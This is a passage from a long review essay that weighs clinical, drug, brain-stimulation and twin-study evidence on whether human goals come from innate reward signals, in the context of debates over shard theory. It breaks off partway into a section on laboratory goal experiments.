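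In *One-year metreleptin in Colombian sisters with congenital leptin deficiency*, Yupanqui-Lozno, Huertas-Quintero and colleagues (2025) treated two sisters in their twenties with a synthetic form of leptin. In a year, the older sister's body mass index fell from 59 to 38 and the younger's from 60 to 48. Their scores on a depression scale fell from 12 to 6 and from 17 to 2. The study had no control group. According to their food records, the sisters ate only about 1,400 and 1,600 calories a day before treatment. That seems far too little for women who weighed over 130 kilograms, so their weight loss is better evidence than the records.

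These findings are nearly all about eating, bodies and mood. They show that restoring one signal can transform an appetite, but we don't know whether any of these patients came to want a different job or different friends.

### Less desire for food, alcohol and sex

Semaglutide and related drugs imitate GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after meals. In a 2017 experiment by Blundell and colleagues, 30 people with obesity ate about a quarter less at unrestricted meals after 12 weeks of semaglutide than after 12 weeks of placebo, and had fewer cravings. In a larger trial by Wilding and colleagues (2021), people on the drug lost about 15% of their weight in 68 weeks, against about 2% on placebo. Participants who were followed for a year after stopping the drug regained about two-thirds of the lost weight, so semaglutide seems to lower appetite only while people take it.

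The drugs may also reduce the desire for alcohol. In 2025, Hendershot and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 48 adults with alcohol use disorder received low doses of semaglutide or placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide craved alcohol less, drank less in a laboratory session and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they did not drink on significantly fewer days. They may have kept the habit of having a drink but lost some of the desire for another, though the trial was too small and too short to establish this.

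It is unclear how much of the effect comes through reward. Chen and Macosko write that hundreds of cell groups in the Steering Subsystem have receptors for GLP-1, and that some of these groups affect how rewarding a drug of abuse feels. But GLP-1 drugs also act on the Learning Subsystem. In the striatum they affect craving, and in the hippocampus they affect the pull of places and cues that someone connects with drug use.

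People who ask for semaglutide already want to weigh less, perhaps for their health or their looks. Hunger had made it hard for them to lose weight, and they still want to when the hunger fades. Byrnes could attribute the wish to look slim to a drive for approval, and Millidge could attribute it to an ideal absorbed from other people. In either case, a drug that weakens one drive can leave a competing goal intact and make it easier to pursue.

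Sex hormones provide better-controlled evidence. Finkelstein and colleagues (2013) gave about 400 healthy men aged 20 to 50 a drug that suppresses their own testosterone, then randomly assigned them to a placebo gel or one of several doses of testosterone gel for 16 weeks. Sexual desire fell in men who got little or no testosterone. Because doses were assigned at random, differences in personality or upbringing are unlikely to explain this result. Half of the men also took a drug that stops the body from turning testosterone into oestrogen, and they lost more desire, so both hormones appear to matter.

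Sixteen weeks is too short to learn much about marriages or careers, but men with prostate cancer may take similar drugs for years. Many lose most of their interest in sex, and some are distressed about it, often because of what it means for their partner. A man who regrets losing his desire still wants something that the desire used to help him get. If he had learned to value his marriage only because sex was rewarding, he should gradually value it less once sex stops being rewarding. But his wife's company is also rewarding, so a lasting marriage isn't evidence for or against the outsized claim.

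### Compulsions in people with Parkinson's disease

In Parkinson's disease, dopamine neurons die and people find it hard to move. Dopamine agonists, which act on the same receptors as dopamine, relieve these symptoms, but they can also cause some patients to start gambling, shopping, overeating or seeking sex in ways they can't control. This is surprising because doctors generally describe people with Parkinson's as industrious, cautious and uninterested in novelty, as the review *The role of dopamine in risk taking* notes.

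Weintraub and colleagues (2010) interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada and found at least one of these four compulsions in 13.6%. Among patients on an agonist the figure was 17.1%, and among the others it was 6.9%. Early results that MDedge reported from a conference show a similar ratio for each behaviour:

| Compulsion | On an agonist | Not on an agonist |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
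| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders in patients with Parkinson* notes that a drug manufacturer supported the study. The researchers chose patients at random from clinic visits, but doctors had decided who took an agonist. Doctors may prescribe agonists more often to younger patients, who are more prone to these compulsions. Still, two studies found that patients who had not yet taken any medication had no more compulsions than healthy people, so the disease itself is an unlikely cause.

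A single interview also misses people who develop compulsions later. French researchers followed 411 patients, and about 45% developed a compulsion within five years, according to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s patients may be higher than thought*. The true figure could be higher, because some patients hide the problem from their doctors. They may do so out of embarrassment, which would suggest that they still care what other people think of them.

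The particular compulsion varies with sex and place. In Weintraub's study, men and women had compulsions at about the same rate, but sexual compulsions were more common in men, and buying and binge eating in women. Compulsions were also more common in the United States than in Canada. In *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder in Southern Brazilian Parkinson's*, half of the 42 affected patients binged on food, whereas gambling and sex were the most frequent compulsions in another clinic's sample of 805. These studies used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the drug makes people pursue rewards harder and that something else, such as opportunity, helps determine which rewards.

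Some patients with Parkinson's disease start to spend excessive time on hobbies. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, 14.7% reported excessive hobbies, over three times as many as reported gambling. Researchers count writing and artistic work among these hobbies. Someone who begins to paint for ten hours a day has changed their goals, not only an appetite. But patients may also sort or take apart objects for hours with no purpose, so a few of these hobbies may be closer to repetitive movements than to goals.

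These patients' new pursuits don't show that their reward function changed, because a change in how they learn could by itself make gambling attractive. Before treatment, people with Parkinson's learn normally from punishments but poorly from rewards. Dopamine agonists reverse this pattern, so a patient taking them could learn more from wins than from losses.

Suppose that each play costs 1 and that one play in ten pays out 8, for a net gain of 7. On average the player loses 0.2 per play. If he corrects his estimate by the same fraction of the error after wins and losses, the value V of playing settles around −0.2, and he stops. Now suppose that a drug makes him correct 20% of the error after a win and only 5% after a loss. His estimate settles, on average, where the upward and downward corrections balance:

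0.1 × 0.20 × (7 − V) = 0.9 × 0.05 × (V + 1)

This gives V ≈ 1.5. The machine now attracts him, although his reward function hasn't changed. The machine pays no more than before, and he gets the same reward from each win.

Agonists may also affect vigour, or how energetically someone pursues anything. In one study, patients who stopped taking them after brain surgery had fewer compulsions but became more apathetic. The drugs may therefore change at least reward, learning and vigour, and we can't tell from the gambling how much each contributes.

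The timing of the compulsions gives some support to the learning explanation. In one study, they typically appeared about two years after patients began taking an agonist. If the drug simply made gambling very enjoyable from the first tablet, they would probably appear sooner. But doses often rise over time, which could also explain the delay.

The evidence is mixed on whether the compulsions go away when patients reduce or stop the drug. *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease*, a review, says lowering the dose usually helps. But Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2017), in *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use with impulse control*, found that compulsions remained common even after patients had cut their dose by more than half. Among those who stopped entirely, compulsions were no longer statistically significantly more common than among people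 who had never taken agonists. Patients with the worst compulsions may have been the most likely to cut their dose, which would make cutting look less useful than it is. A learned value could also outlast the drug. Once the learning of the player in the example is back to normal, he still has to keep playing and losing before his estimate falls below zero again.

### Drugs that take over some lives

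Addictive drugs can influence goals without changing the reward function. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so the brain learns as if something very good had happened. Someone dependent on it may lose a job, a home and the trust of their children, and still organise each day around the next dose. Addiction is among the best evidence for Byrnes's view because it shows a strong, artificial reward displacing life projects, which the appetite studies could not show.

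But most people who try most drugs do not become dependent. Two large American surveys provide estimates of the share who do, for each drug. Anthony and colleagues (1994) counted how many users had ever been dependent by the time of the interview. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated how many would become dependent at some point in their lives.

| Drug | Anthony and colleagues | Lopez-Quintero and colleagues |
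|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

The figures for tobacco differ so much partly because the later survey did not count people who had only tried a few cigarettes. These rates depend heavily on who counts as a user. Counting someone who tried heroin once and disliked it lowers the percentage, though the drug may never have brought them much reward.

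Even so, reward alone can't easily explain the numbers. Three-quarters of heroin users in the earlier survey had never become dependent. Some of them presumably enjoyed the drug but stopped because they had work in the morning or had seen what happened to a friend. Their existing goals and what they knew about addiction affected how many rewards they went on to receive. The same applies to people who never try heroin because they expect to like it too much.

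The sociologist Lee Robins found more direct evidence of the influence of circumstances when she studied American soldiers who came home from Vietnam in 1971. Nearly half had tried heroin or opium there, and about a fifth had been addicted. Only about 5% of the addicted men became addicted again in their first year back, and about 12% did so within three years. These men had the same reward function in both countries, and they already knew how the drug felt. But at home the drug's price and purity were different, they kept different company, they were away from the danger and boredom of the war, and they had different things they could do with their days.

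This was not an experiment, and several things changed at once. The army also tested men's urine before they flew home and kept back those who failed, which gave drug users a strong reason to quit. Robins's result is still a rare example of the second half of the two-way test, in which reward stays fixed and something else changes. The change of circumstances was enough to make most of the men who had been addicted stop pursuing an extremely powerful reward.

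### Depression and electrical stimulation

Depression affects many more goals than a change in hunger or sexual desire. Adults who become depressed often lose interest in their work, their friends and hobbies they have loved since childhood. Byrnes's model can explain this. If the brain assigns a lower value to every thought, no plan is attractive enough to act on. And if an activity is miserable each time someone tries it, its learned value will fall, even if they used to love it.

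It's harder to show that reward is what has changed. In several small studies, people with depression rated sugar water about as pleasant as healthy people did. They may enjoy some rewards normally but expect less from them, or find it harder to make an effort. In a 2012 experiment by Treadway and colleagues, participants chose between an easy task for a little money and a hard one for more. Those with depression chose the hard task less often than those without.

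Either explanation would produce that result. Suppose a woman expects a reward of 5 from seeing friends, and the effort of going out subtracts 3. The net value is 2, so she goes. If she expects only half the reward, the net value is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 and she stays at home. She also stays at home if the reward is still 5 but exhaustion has doubled the effort, because the net value is then 5 − 6 = −1. Depression can bring poor sleep, fatigue and gloomy beliefs, and it often begins after a divorce or the loss of a job, so circumstances may have changed as well.

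Depression seems able to keep people from acting on learned goals without erasing them. A depressed father may do almost nothing with his children and feel terrible about it. If he had stopped wanting to be a good father, he would have no reason for the guilt. When people recover, they commonly go back to the same family and occupation, although practical ties, such as a mortgage or a contract, also draw them back.

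Electrical stimulation can produce some of these feelings within seconds. Chen and Macosko cite cases in which a current in the midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame, déjà vu or extreme generosity. In the case of despair, which Bejjani and colleagues described in 1999, doctors were testing an electrode meant to help a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease move. When they used a contact slightly too deep, she began to cry and told them she no longer wanted to live. She had no history of depression. The feeling went away within about a minute and a half of the current stopping.

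For those few minutes, the woman lost even the wish to stay alive, one of the broadest goals a person can have. The change was too quick for her to have learned it from new rewards. The case supports Byrnes's idea that circuits deep in the brain can override learned values. It also shows that her learned values remained, because she wanted to live again as soon as the current was off. But doctors publish cases like this because they are striking, and most patients with electrodes have no such reaction. Current also spreads to nearby fibres, so it may have affected her mood through the cortex.

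Portenoy and colleagues described a case in 1986 that lasted much longer. A woman with chronic pain had an electrode in her thalamus, a structure just above the midbrain, and could control the current herself. The stimulation produced erotic sensations, and she came to use it all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. At times she begged relatives to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back. Stimulation had taken over her behaviour, as it had in Olds and Milner's rats, but part of her still wanted her former life.

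### What people avoid without fear or pain

If the fear of death, one of Christiano's counterexamples, is a single inborn trait, damage to one part of the brain should be able to remove it. The most famous candidate for such a loss is S.M., a woman who lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to a rare genetic disease.

Feinstein and colleagues (2011) took S.M. to a shop that sold snakes and spiders, walked her through a haunted house and showed her frightening films, and she showed no fear. She had told them that she hated snakes, yet in the shop she held one and repeatedly asked to touch more dangerous ones. When a man had once put a knife to her throat in a park at night, she remained calm, and she walked through the same park the next day. She had nevertheless raised three sons, and she reported other emotions, including happiness and sadness. So her goals as a mother seem to have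 survived without the ordinary feeling of fear.

Two years later, the same group asked S.M. and a pair of twins with similar brain damage to breathe air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel as if they are suffocating. All three panicked, but only 3 of 12 healthy volunteers did. S.M. tore at her mask and said afterwards that it was the worst fear she had ever felt.

The brain must therefore have a way to produce terror without the amygdala, at least in response to suffocation. This would fit Turner's view that genes respond to simple signals instead of the idea of death. A brainstem circuit can detect too much carbon dioxide in the blood, whereas a man with a knife frightens only someone who understands what knives do or has learned to fear them. What we call the fear of death may be several separate reactions, to suffocation, pain, heights and so on, which people group together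 once they know that all of these can kill them.

Pain seems to be one of the most important of these drives. Cox and colleagues (2006) described six children from three related families in Pakistan who had never felt pain, because of mutations in a gene that pain-sensing nerves need. All had injured their lips or tongue by biting them, and most had broken bones. The researchers had first heard of a boy who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died before his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off the roof of a house.

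The boy's case suggests how much ordinary caution depends on negative reward, in this case pain. Most children learn early on, from many small falls, that jumping from high places hurts. He could not learn this from falling, and because he earned money and attention by doing dangerous things, his experience may even have taught him to take risks. But children with this condition can learn caution from their parents, who teach them to check for wounds, test the temperature of bathwater and see a doctor after a fall. Many live to be adults. These adults avoid burns they would not feel, so they must be acting on what they know.

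Byrnes's explanation of why people avoid death also applies here, since burns lead to infections, scars and hospital stays, which threaten other things people value. A harder test would be whether people who feel no pain or fear still try to stay alive when they have nothing else to live for, but nobody seems to have studied such people.

One Scottish woman feels almost no pain or fear. Habib and colleagues (2019) described her at the age of 66, when she needed almost no painkillers after an operation that is normally very painful. She had often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled the burn. She scored zero on a standard anxiety questionnaire. The researchers found genetic changes that slow the breakdown of a natural substance similar to the active ingredient of cannabis. She had worked as a teacher, married and brought up two children.

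This is only one case, and the same genes may have made her cheerful and forgetful as well as free of pain. She had felt pleasure, affection and presumably hunger all her life, so most of her reward function was intact. Still, she reached her late sixties having felt little pain or dread, and she wanted much the same things as her neighbours.

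## Twin, adoption and family studies of personality and goals

Illness and strong drugs can greatly change a person's drives, but only in a few people. Ordinary genetic differences have much smaller effects, but everyone has them, so researchers can study thousands of people at once. If genes make company slightly more rewarding for some people than for others, people with similar genes should tend to want similar things. Studies of twins and adopted children suggest that they do. The studies also suggest that growing up in the same home makes adults only a little more alike, which counts against the idea that parents train their children's goals through praise and punishment.

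### How twins give an estimate

Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes. Fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds of twin pair usually grow up in the same home, so if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, genes are the likely reason. Researchers use the size of that gap to estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is statistically associated with genetic differences.

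Koenig and colleagues (2005) asked 169 pairs of identical and 104 pairs of fraternal male twins, aged 33 on average, how religious they were. The correlation between brothers' answers was 0.62 for identical twins and 0.42 for fraternal twins. A correlation of 0 would mean that one brother's answer didn't help predict the other's, and 1 would mean that they matched perfectly.

The standard model divides the differences between people into three parts. A stands for genes, C for whatever siblings have in common, such as parents and neighbourhood, and E for everything else, including errors of measurement. Identical twins (MZ, for monozygotic) share all of A and C, while fraternal twins (DZ, for dizygotic) share half of A and all of C:

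rMZ = A + C = 0.62

rDZ = ½A + C = 0.42

Subtracting the second line from the first gives ½A = 0.20, so

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ) = 0.40

C = 2rDZ − rMZ = 0.22

E = 1 − rMZ = 0.38

By this calculation, genes account for 40% of the differences in how religious these men were, and their shared upbringing for 22%. The men also rated how religious they had been while growing up, and those ratings had correlations of 0.69 for identical twins and 0.59 for fraternal twins, which gives 20% for genes and 49% for upbringing. A fuller statistical model gave 44% and 18% for adulthood, and 12% and 56% for the earlier period. Genes therefore seemed to matter more once the men had left home. However, the men were recalling their youth, and two brothers may both have remembered how often the family went to church rather than what each had believed.

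The formulas assume, among other things, that identical twins don't have more similar surroundings just because people know they are identical. Some parents are wrong about which kind of twins they have, and Byrnes's essay *Heritability* reports that studies of such families generally support the assumption. The assumption still holds if parents treat identical twins alike because the twins behave alike, since the similar treatment then originates in the twins' genes.

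The model also assumes that people choose partners at random. Religious people tend to marry each other, so their fraternal twin children share more than half of any genes that affect religiosity. This raises rDZ, which leads the model to overestimate the effect of upbringing and underestimate that of genes.

Other errors inflate heritability estimates. Suppose a strict home makes placid children devout and turns stubborn ones against religion. Identical twins will react the same way, but fraternal twins may not. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, a critic of twin studies, points out in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* that twin models count such combined effects of genes and shared upbringing as heritability. Byrnes cites an adoption study of education that found no such effects, but that doesn't rule them out for religion or ambition.

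Genes can also act in combination. Fraternal twins share about half of their genes, but only about a quarter of particular pairs of genes. Suppose that genes acting singly account for 20% of the differences in some trait, genes acting in pairs for 30%, and upbringing for 15%. Then rMZ is 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.65, and rDZ is 0.10 + 0.075 + 0.15 = 0.325. The formulas give 65% for genes and zero for upbringing, although upbringing accounts for 15%.

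Byrnes thinks such combinations are important for personality, so he relies on adoption studies to show that the effect of upbringing is small. Adopted siblings grow up in the same home without being genetically related, and some biological siblings grow up in different homes. Siblings raised apart are generally about as similar in personality as siblings raised together. Adoption studies have their own problems, because agencies don't place babies at random and rarely place them in very poor or violent homes.

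### Personality, interests and life goals

Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits: extraversion, openness, agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism. Twin studies attribute 40 to 60% of the differences between people in these traits to genes and almost none to shared upbringing. Betsworth and colleagues (1994) combined data from twins and adoptive families to study vocational interests, such as a liking for outdoor or artistic work. They estimated that genes accounted for 36% of the differences in these interests and shared upbringing for 9%.

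Life goals are closer to the outsized claim than personality traits are, because the claim concerns what people pursue, not how they typically behave. In *Nature and nurture of the interplay between personality traits and major life goals* (2010), Bleidorn, Kandler and colleagues studied 217 pairs of identical and 112 pairs of fraternal German twins, with an average age of 39. The twins rated how important 24 goals were to them over their lifetime. Some goals, such as having a prestigious position or leading an exciting life, concerned power, achievement and variety, which psychologists group as agency. Others, such as helping people or having many friends, belonged to communion. Almost six years later, 193 of the pairs rated the goals again.

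Genes accounted for 29% of the differences in agency goals at the first measurement and 33% at the second. For communion goals, the figures were 36% and 26%. The researchers found no significant effect of shared upbringing, but the sample had so few fraternal twins that they could easily have missed a modest one.

*The winding roads to adulthood* (Rimfeld, Malanchini and colleagues, 2021), a much larger study, examined 57 traits in nearly 5,000 pairs of British twins aged 21 to 25. The traits included aspirations, purpose in life, and attitudes to marriage, money and work. Every trait was heritable to some degree.

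| What the study measured | Genes | Shared upbringing | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five broad personality traits | 40–60% | almost none | 40–60% |
| Vocational interests (Betsworth and colleagues) | 36% | 9% | 55% |
| Religiosity in adult men (Koenig and colleagues) | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| Agency goals (Bleidorn and colleagues) | 29–33% | none detected | 67–71% |
| Communion goals (Bleidorn and colleagues) | 26–36% | none detected | 64–74% |
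| Average of 57 traits in young adults (Rimfeld and colleagues) | 34% | about 7% | 59% |

The last column is the largest for most of these traits, but it is hard to interpret because it mixes lasting influences with passing ones. It includes experiences that only one twin had, such as an inspiring teacher or a bad accident, but also changes in mood that lead someone to rate "help other people" as a 4 on Monday and a 5 on Friday.

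Bleidorn's team also checked whether genes affect goals only through personality. Extraverts valued both communion and agency goals more than introverts did. Agreeable people valued communion more and agency slightly less. At the first assessment, the genes that influenced personality accounted for 68% of the genetic influence on communion goals but only 41% of that on agency goals. So genes seem to influence what people want in ways that personality questionnaires don't capture. Differences in reward could be the reason, but the study didn't measure reward.

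### Estimates from DNA

Heritability depends on the population, and estimates of it also depend heavily on the method. Geneticists can now look for the genes directly, which usually gives lower estimates than twin studies. Turkheimer warns in *Missing Heritability Revisited* that heritability is not a fixed biological quantity that better methods will eventually pin down.

Researchers first searched for single genes with large effects on traits such as intelligence and depression, and mostly failed, as *Missing Heritability* recounts. They now add up thousands of tiny associations between genetic variants and a trait to give each person a polygenic score. Even so, Sallis, Davey Smith and Munafò (2018) concluded in *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* that researchers had had relatively little success finding the genes that influence personality. In Rimfeld's sample,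 common genetic variants accounted for only about 10% of the differences in the 57 traits, whereas the twin method put the genetic contribution at 34%.

Comparisons within families reduce some estimates of genetic influence further. The daughter of two professors inherits their genes and also grows up among their books. A polygenic score for education can reflect both and so overstate the effect of her own genes. Researchers can correct for this by comparing siblings or accounting for the parents' DNA.

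*Heritability* cites a large study, described in a book by Turkheimer, in which a polygenic score accounted for 13% of the differences in education between unrelated people, but only 3% after researchers controlled for the parents' DNA. For height, the share fell much less, from 34% to 28%. Genes that parents did not pass on also helped to predict how long their child stayed in education, presumably because those genes had affected the home the parents provided.

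More complete DNA data have brought DNA-based estimates of heritability closer to estimates from relatives. In 2025, Wainschtein and colleagues analysed the whole genomes of about 350,000 people in Britain. Across 34 traits and diseases, the variants they examined accounted for an average of about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives in the same database. But they compared unrelated people, so family background could still inflate the figures for traits like education. Their result makes it less likely that the heritability found for bodily traits was spurious, but it doesn't show how much genes affect life goals.

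Turkheimer thinks the low within-family figures should make people more modest about genetic explanations of behaviour. Byrnes replies that if Turkheimer's three children had been identical triplets, they would have been much more alike. Byrnes suspects that polygenic scores for personality do badly because they add up the effects of single genes and miss the effects of combinations. Both may be right, because the accuracy of a polygenic score shows how well we can currently predict traits from a list of genetic variants, whereas identical twins show how similar two people become when all their genes match.

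### Where upbringing matters

Shared upbringing strongly affects a few things, including which religion people belong to. Hatemi and McDermott (2012) found that in the United States it also strongly affects which political party people identify with, but not how liberal or conservative they are. These findings fit the distinction between broad and specific goals. A woman's genes may influence how much she wants to belong to a religious community, while her parents largely determine whether that community is a church or a mosque.

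Education is another exception. Byrnes argues that this is because most people decide whether to go to university while they still live with their parents, who may also offer to pay.

Parents can also make their children aware of possibilities. Byrnes's example is Churubusco, a small town in Indiana. An average American has perhaps a 1-in-100,000 chance of living there as an adult, but someone who grew up there has a far higher chance. This effect would barely register in a study of where Americans live, however large it was for the few people concerned. Parents can similarly make a child more likely to take up an obscure hobby or an unusual job.

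For the same reason, some things parents do could still matter even if the average effect of upbringing is small. If one parent in 10,000 could teach a child to manage anxiety for life, the effect would be too rare to show up in twin studies. Severe neglect and malnutrition can do lasting harm, but they are rare in the families that researchers usually study. Upbringing has larger effects among families who differ more. For example, children adopted from very poor countries into rich ones have higher intelligence scores as adults than they would otherwise have had.

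### Miller's objection and the replies

In October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that the heritability of human values is evidence against shard theory, which holds that simple innate rewards train people's values. He took the theory to mean that everyone inherits much the same few rewards, so differences in values come from family and culture. But studies have found that political values are about 40% heritable and that food preferences, moral intuitions, religiosity and the wish to be self-employed are also partly heritable.

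Miller also thought that if genes only set up a reward system before birth, their influence should shrink as experience accumulates. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Other heritable differences, such as how people vote or raise their children, don't appear until adulthood.

Finally, Miller rejected Turner's argument that genes can't attach a fear to the concept of death because they can't locate it in the brain. He pointed out that genes build a retina without reading its design from an adult eye, and that natural selection just keeps the variants that work. Pope replied that he and Turner were asking how genes could produce such a fear in a brain that must first learn what death is. The reply is fair, because selection can explain why a trait spread without explaining how it develops in a child.

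Pope said that shard theory doesn't predict any particular level of heritability. His rough guess was that genes account for about half of the differences between people in a typical trait, including values. If the theory doesn't predict a level, Miller's figures can neither refute nor support it.

Byrnes answered that people inherit different reward functions. In his example, Alice has a reward function that would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. As a child she never hears any, so she has no authoritarian views. By forty, she has come across some through the many people she has met and things she has read, and they have felt right to her. Her genes therefore affect her politics more at forty than at ten. He added that the reward function itself changes with age, as when puberty strengthens the sex drive.

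A simple calculation shows how this could make heritability rise. Suppose that parents give their children a starting value for parties, and that each child's genes determine how rewarding a party actually is. Both vary equally from child to child, and independently of each other. Before the first party, all differences in how much the children value parties come from their parents. If each child corrects half the error at every party, then after two parties the value consists of one quarter starting value and three quarters innate reward. Researchers measure variation in squares, so the share due to genes is

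0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.90

After one party heritability is 50%, and after three it is 98%. Real learning is slower, and luck and measurement error would keep heritability well below 100%, but it would still rise.

If genes instead set people's starting estimates, and circumstances determined how rewarding parties were, heritability would fall from 100% to 50%, then 10%, then 2%. Rising heritability is therefore better evidence for inherited differences in reward than for inherited starting estimates, at least for things people try often.

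However, heritability does not always rise with age. Miller's example is intelligence, which is an ability rather than a goal. He also cites an analysis in which the heritability of personality fell slightly with age, and in Bleidorn's study the heritability of communion goals was lower at the second measurement. Religiosity and political ideology do seem to become more heritable as people reach adulthood, but Byrnes says he doesn't know what kind of reward function would draw someone to authoritarianism. He has shown that heritable values are compatible with learning from reward, but not that they come from it.

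### How little of the reward parents control

Byrnes distinguishes the rewards parents give a child from the child's own reward function. Parents can praise a child, but the child's reward function determines whether the praise feels good. Byrnes thinks some people confuse the two when they assume that parents must be able to shape children because children learn from reward.

Parents' praise is also less well timed and less precise than the brain's own rewards. In Byrnes's illustration, a boy who enjoys defiant thoughts may have them 3,000 times a day, and each one is rewarding at once. His parents may praise him a few times a day, and they can't see what he is thinking. His mother may praise him for practising the piano when he sat there for half an hour imagining a football match, or for playing nicely when he had secretly hit his sister. A teenager may even find a parent's praise unpleasant.

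A child will learn to do whatever feels best in his parents' company, which may differ from what they want him to learn. For example, he might learn to hide a broken vase to avoid a scolding. He will learn other habits with his friends, and as an adult he will keep whichever habits suit his life then. So parents could strongly affect how a child behaves at home but have little effect on how he behaves as an adult.

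This would explain why shared upbringing matters more in childhood than later. But the figure of 3,000 is made up for the comparison, and Byrnes admits that scientists don't know what innate reward could make defiant thoughts enjoyable. Parents also influence which rewards a child encounters. They can keep a girl from finding out that she loves to swim by never letting her near water, and they choose the town, the school and often the first friends.

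### Whether early learning sticks

Byrnes thinks people keep relearning their goals. His evidence includes the weak influence of upbringing on adults and the speed at which attitudes can change across a whole society. In a 2025 exchange, another writer agreed that adults can learn but thought that childhood learning usually lasts, because the circumstances that would overwrite it are rare.

They agreed that some things learned in childhood can last. Regional accents are the standard example. Byrnes suspects that the part of the cortex responsible for accents almost stops learning after childhood, and he doesn't think this happens with goals. Even accents are not completely fixed. The other writer moved from Australia to the United States at 25, and ten years later had so little accent left that few people could guess where it came from.

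Childhood phobias last for a different reason. Suppose a dog bit a girl when she was five, and she now values meeting a dog at −5. If each harmless dog brought a reward of 0, her estimate would soon rise towards 0. But the sight of a dog terrifies her, and the terror is a reward of −5, so her prediction error is zero and her estimate stays at −5. Byrnes thinks phobias are unusual in this respect. Someone who loved parties as a child but now finds them miserable and embarrassing will probably stop going after a few attempts, as people with depression often do.

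People can also remain stuck because they never try something. Byrnes uses this to explain an odd result from a survey of readers of a niche online community. Among those with exactly one sibling, 72% were the older child, although birth order has little or no effect on personality in general. He suggests that a younger child who would enjoy such a community may never discover it because they copy an older sibling's more conventional interests, while an older child has nobody to copy and keeps looking. The explanation is plausible, but Byrnes proposed it after seeing the result.

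The other writer's best argument was that people choose surroundings that keep rewarding their early tastes. A boy who learns that he likes attention more than anything else may go into politics, where he gets plenty of it. A girl who learns the violin at six can enjoy playing in a quartet at thirty, whereas an adult beginner faces years of unpleasant practice first. The boy and the girl would both go on learning from reward all their lives, but an early accident would still determine what they wanted. Byrnes accepted that this can happen but considered it the exception, while the other writer thought it was closer to the rule. Byrnes suspected that they were thinking of different things, since almost everyone has tried both company and solitude by twenty but very few people have tried the violin.

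Twin studies support Byrnes less here than he suggests. They show that the influences siblings share mostly fade, but an influence on only one twin could last for life. If a teacher praised only one twin's drawing and she became an illustrator, the formulas would count that influence under E, along with measurement error. However, when researchers have measured differences in siblings' experiences, such as their friends, teachers and treatment by parents, they have found almost no reliable effects on how the siblings turn out. If early accidents do determine goals, they seem to do so in ways too varied to show up in averages.

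The German twins' answers suggest that goals are only moderately stable. Scores measured almost six years apart correlated at 0.64 for agency goals and 0.61 for communion goals, compared with more than 0.80 for each personality trait. So even people around forty change their minds about what matters in life, though some of the difference between goals and traits may come from the shorter questionnaire used for goals.

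### Different causes, same heritability

Suppose a twin study finds that the wish to play the cello for a living is 40% heritable. Genes might make music more pleasurable for some people, as Byrnes would expect. They might make some infants attend more to sounds, which would be an innate prior. They might give some people long fingers and a good ear, so that they improve faster with practice. Or they might make some children clumsy at football, so they spend their afternoons indoors with an instrument. All four routes could produce the same correlations between twins.

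A participant in Byrnes's debates gave a similar example involving fear. A small, weak person has more reason to fear aggressive people, so genes for body size could make someone anxious even if everyone had the same reward function. Cannell suggested that genes might affect how curious a person is and how fast different parts of the brain learn. Genes also affect what happens to people. *Genetic and environmental correlations between subjective wellbeing and experience of life events* found that some of the same genetic influences affect both adolescents' wellbeing and how many good things happen to them. The genetic overlap with good events was larger for ambition and grit than for gratitude, perhaps because ambitious teenagers do more to bring those events about.

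Genes can even affect a trait through other people's prejudices. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that starves and bullies children with red hair. Genes for red hair would then be associated with low intelligence scores, and this association would count as heritability in a twin study. If a society kept red-haired people out of the professions, the same genes might be associated with modest ambitions. Fuentes and Bird argue for such reasons that heritability doesn't measure how much nature contributes compared with nurture (*Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure of complex human behavioral*, 2022).

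To find out which route matters, researchers would again need to measure the drive separately from the goal, for example by testing how twins respond to a stranger's praise. Personality questionnaires are a poor substitute because asking people whether they enjoy company is too close to asking whether they want friends.

Heritability also leaves out whatever everyone has in common, including drives such as hunger that hardly vary from person to person. Genes give nearly everyone two arms, but the number of arms has low heritability because most of the differences come from accidents. Twin studies also miss the effects of a culture that all the twins share. The German twins all grew up in one country, with much the same schools, laws and ideas about success. If those ideas made all of them want a career, the study's estimate of the effect of upbringing would not include that influence.

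## Laboratory experiments in which a chosen goal acts as a reward

In a laboratory, psychologists can give people a new goal and observe its effects within seconds. Twin studies can't show how people acquire a goal, because the twins already had their goals when they filled in the questionnaires. Byrnes and the shard theorists explain goals mainly as products of earlier rewards, but in these experiments people receive the goal first, and reaching it then acts as a reward.

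### Goals that last for one trial

McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, paid 32 volunteers $30 each to learn by trial and error which choices were likely to succeed. Sometimes a successful choice earned points. At other times, volunteers first saw two abstract patterns, one labelled as the goal, and a choice succeeded if the goal pattern appeared afterwards. The patterns were new on every trial, so they could not have gained value from earlier rewards.

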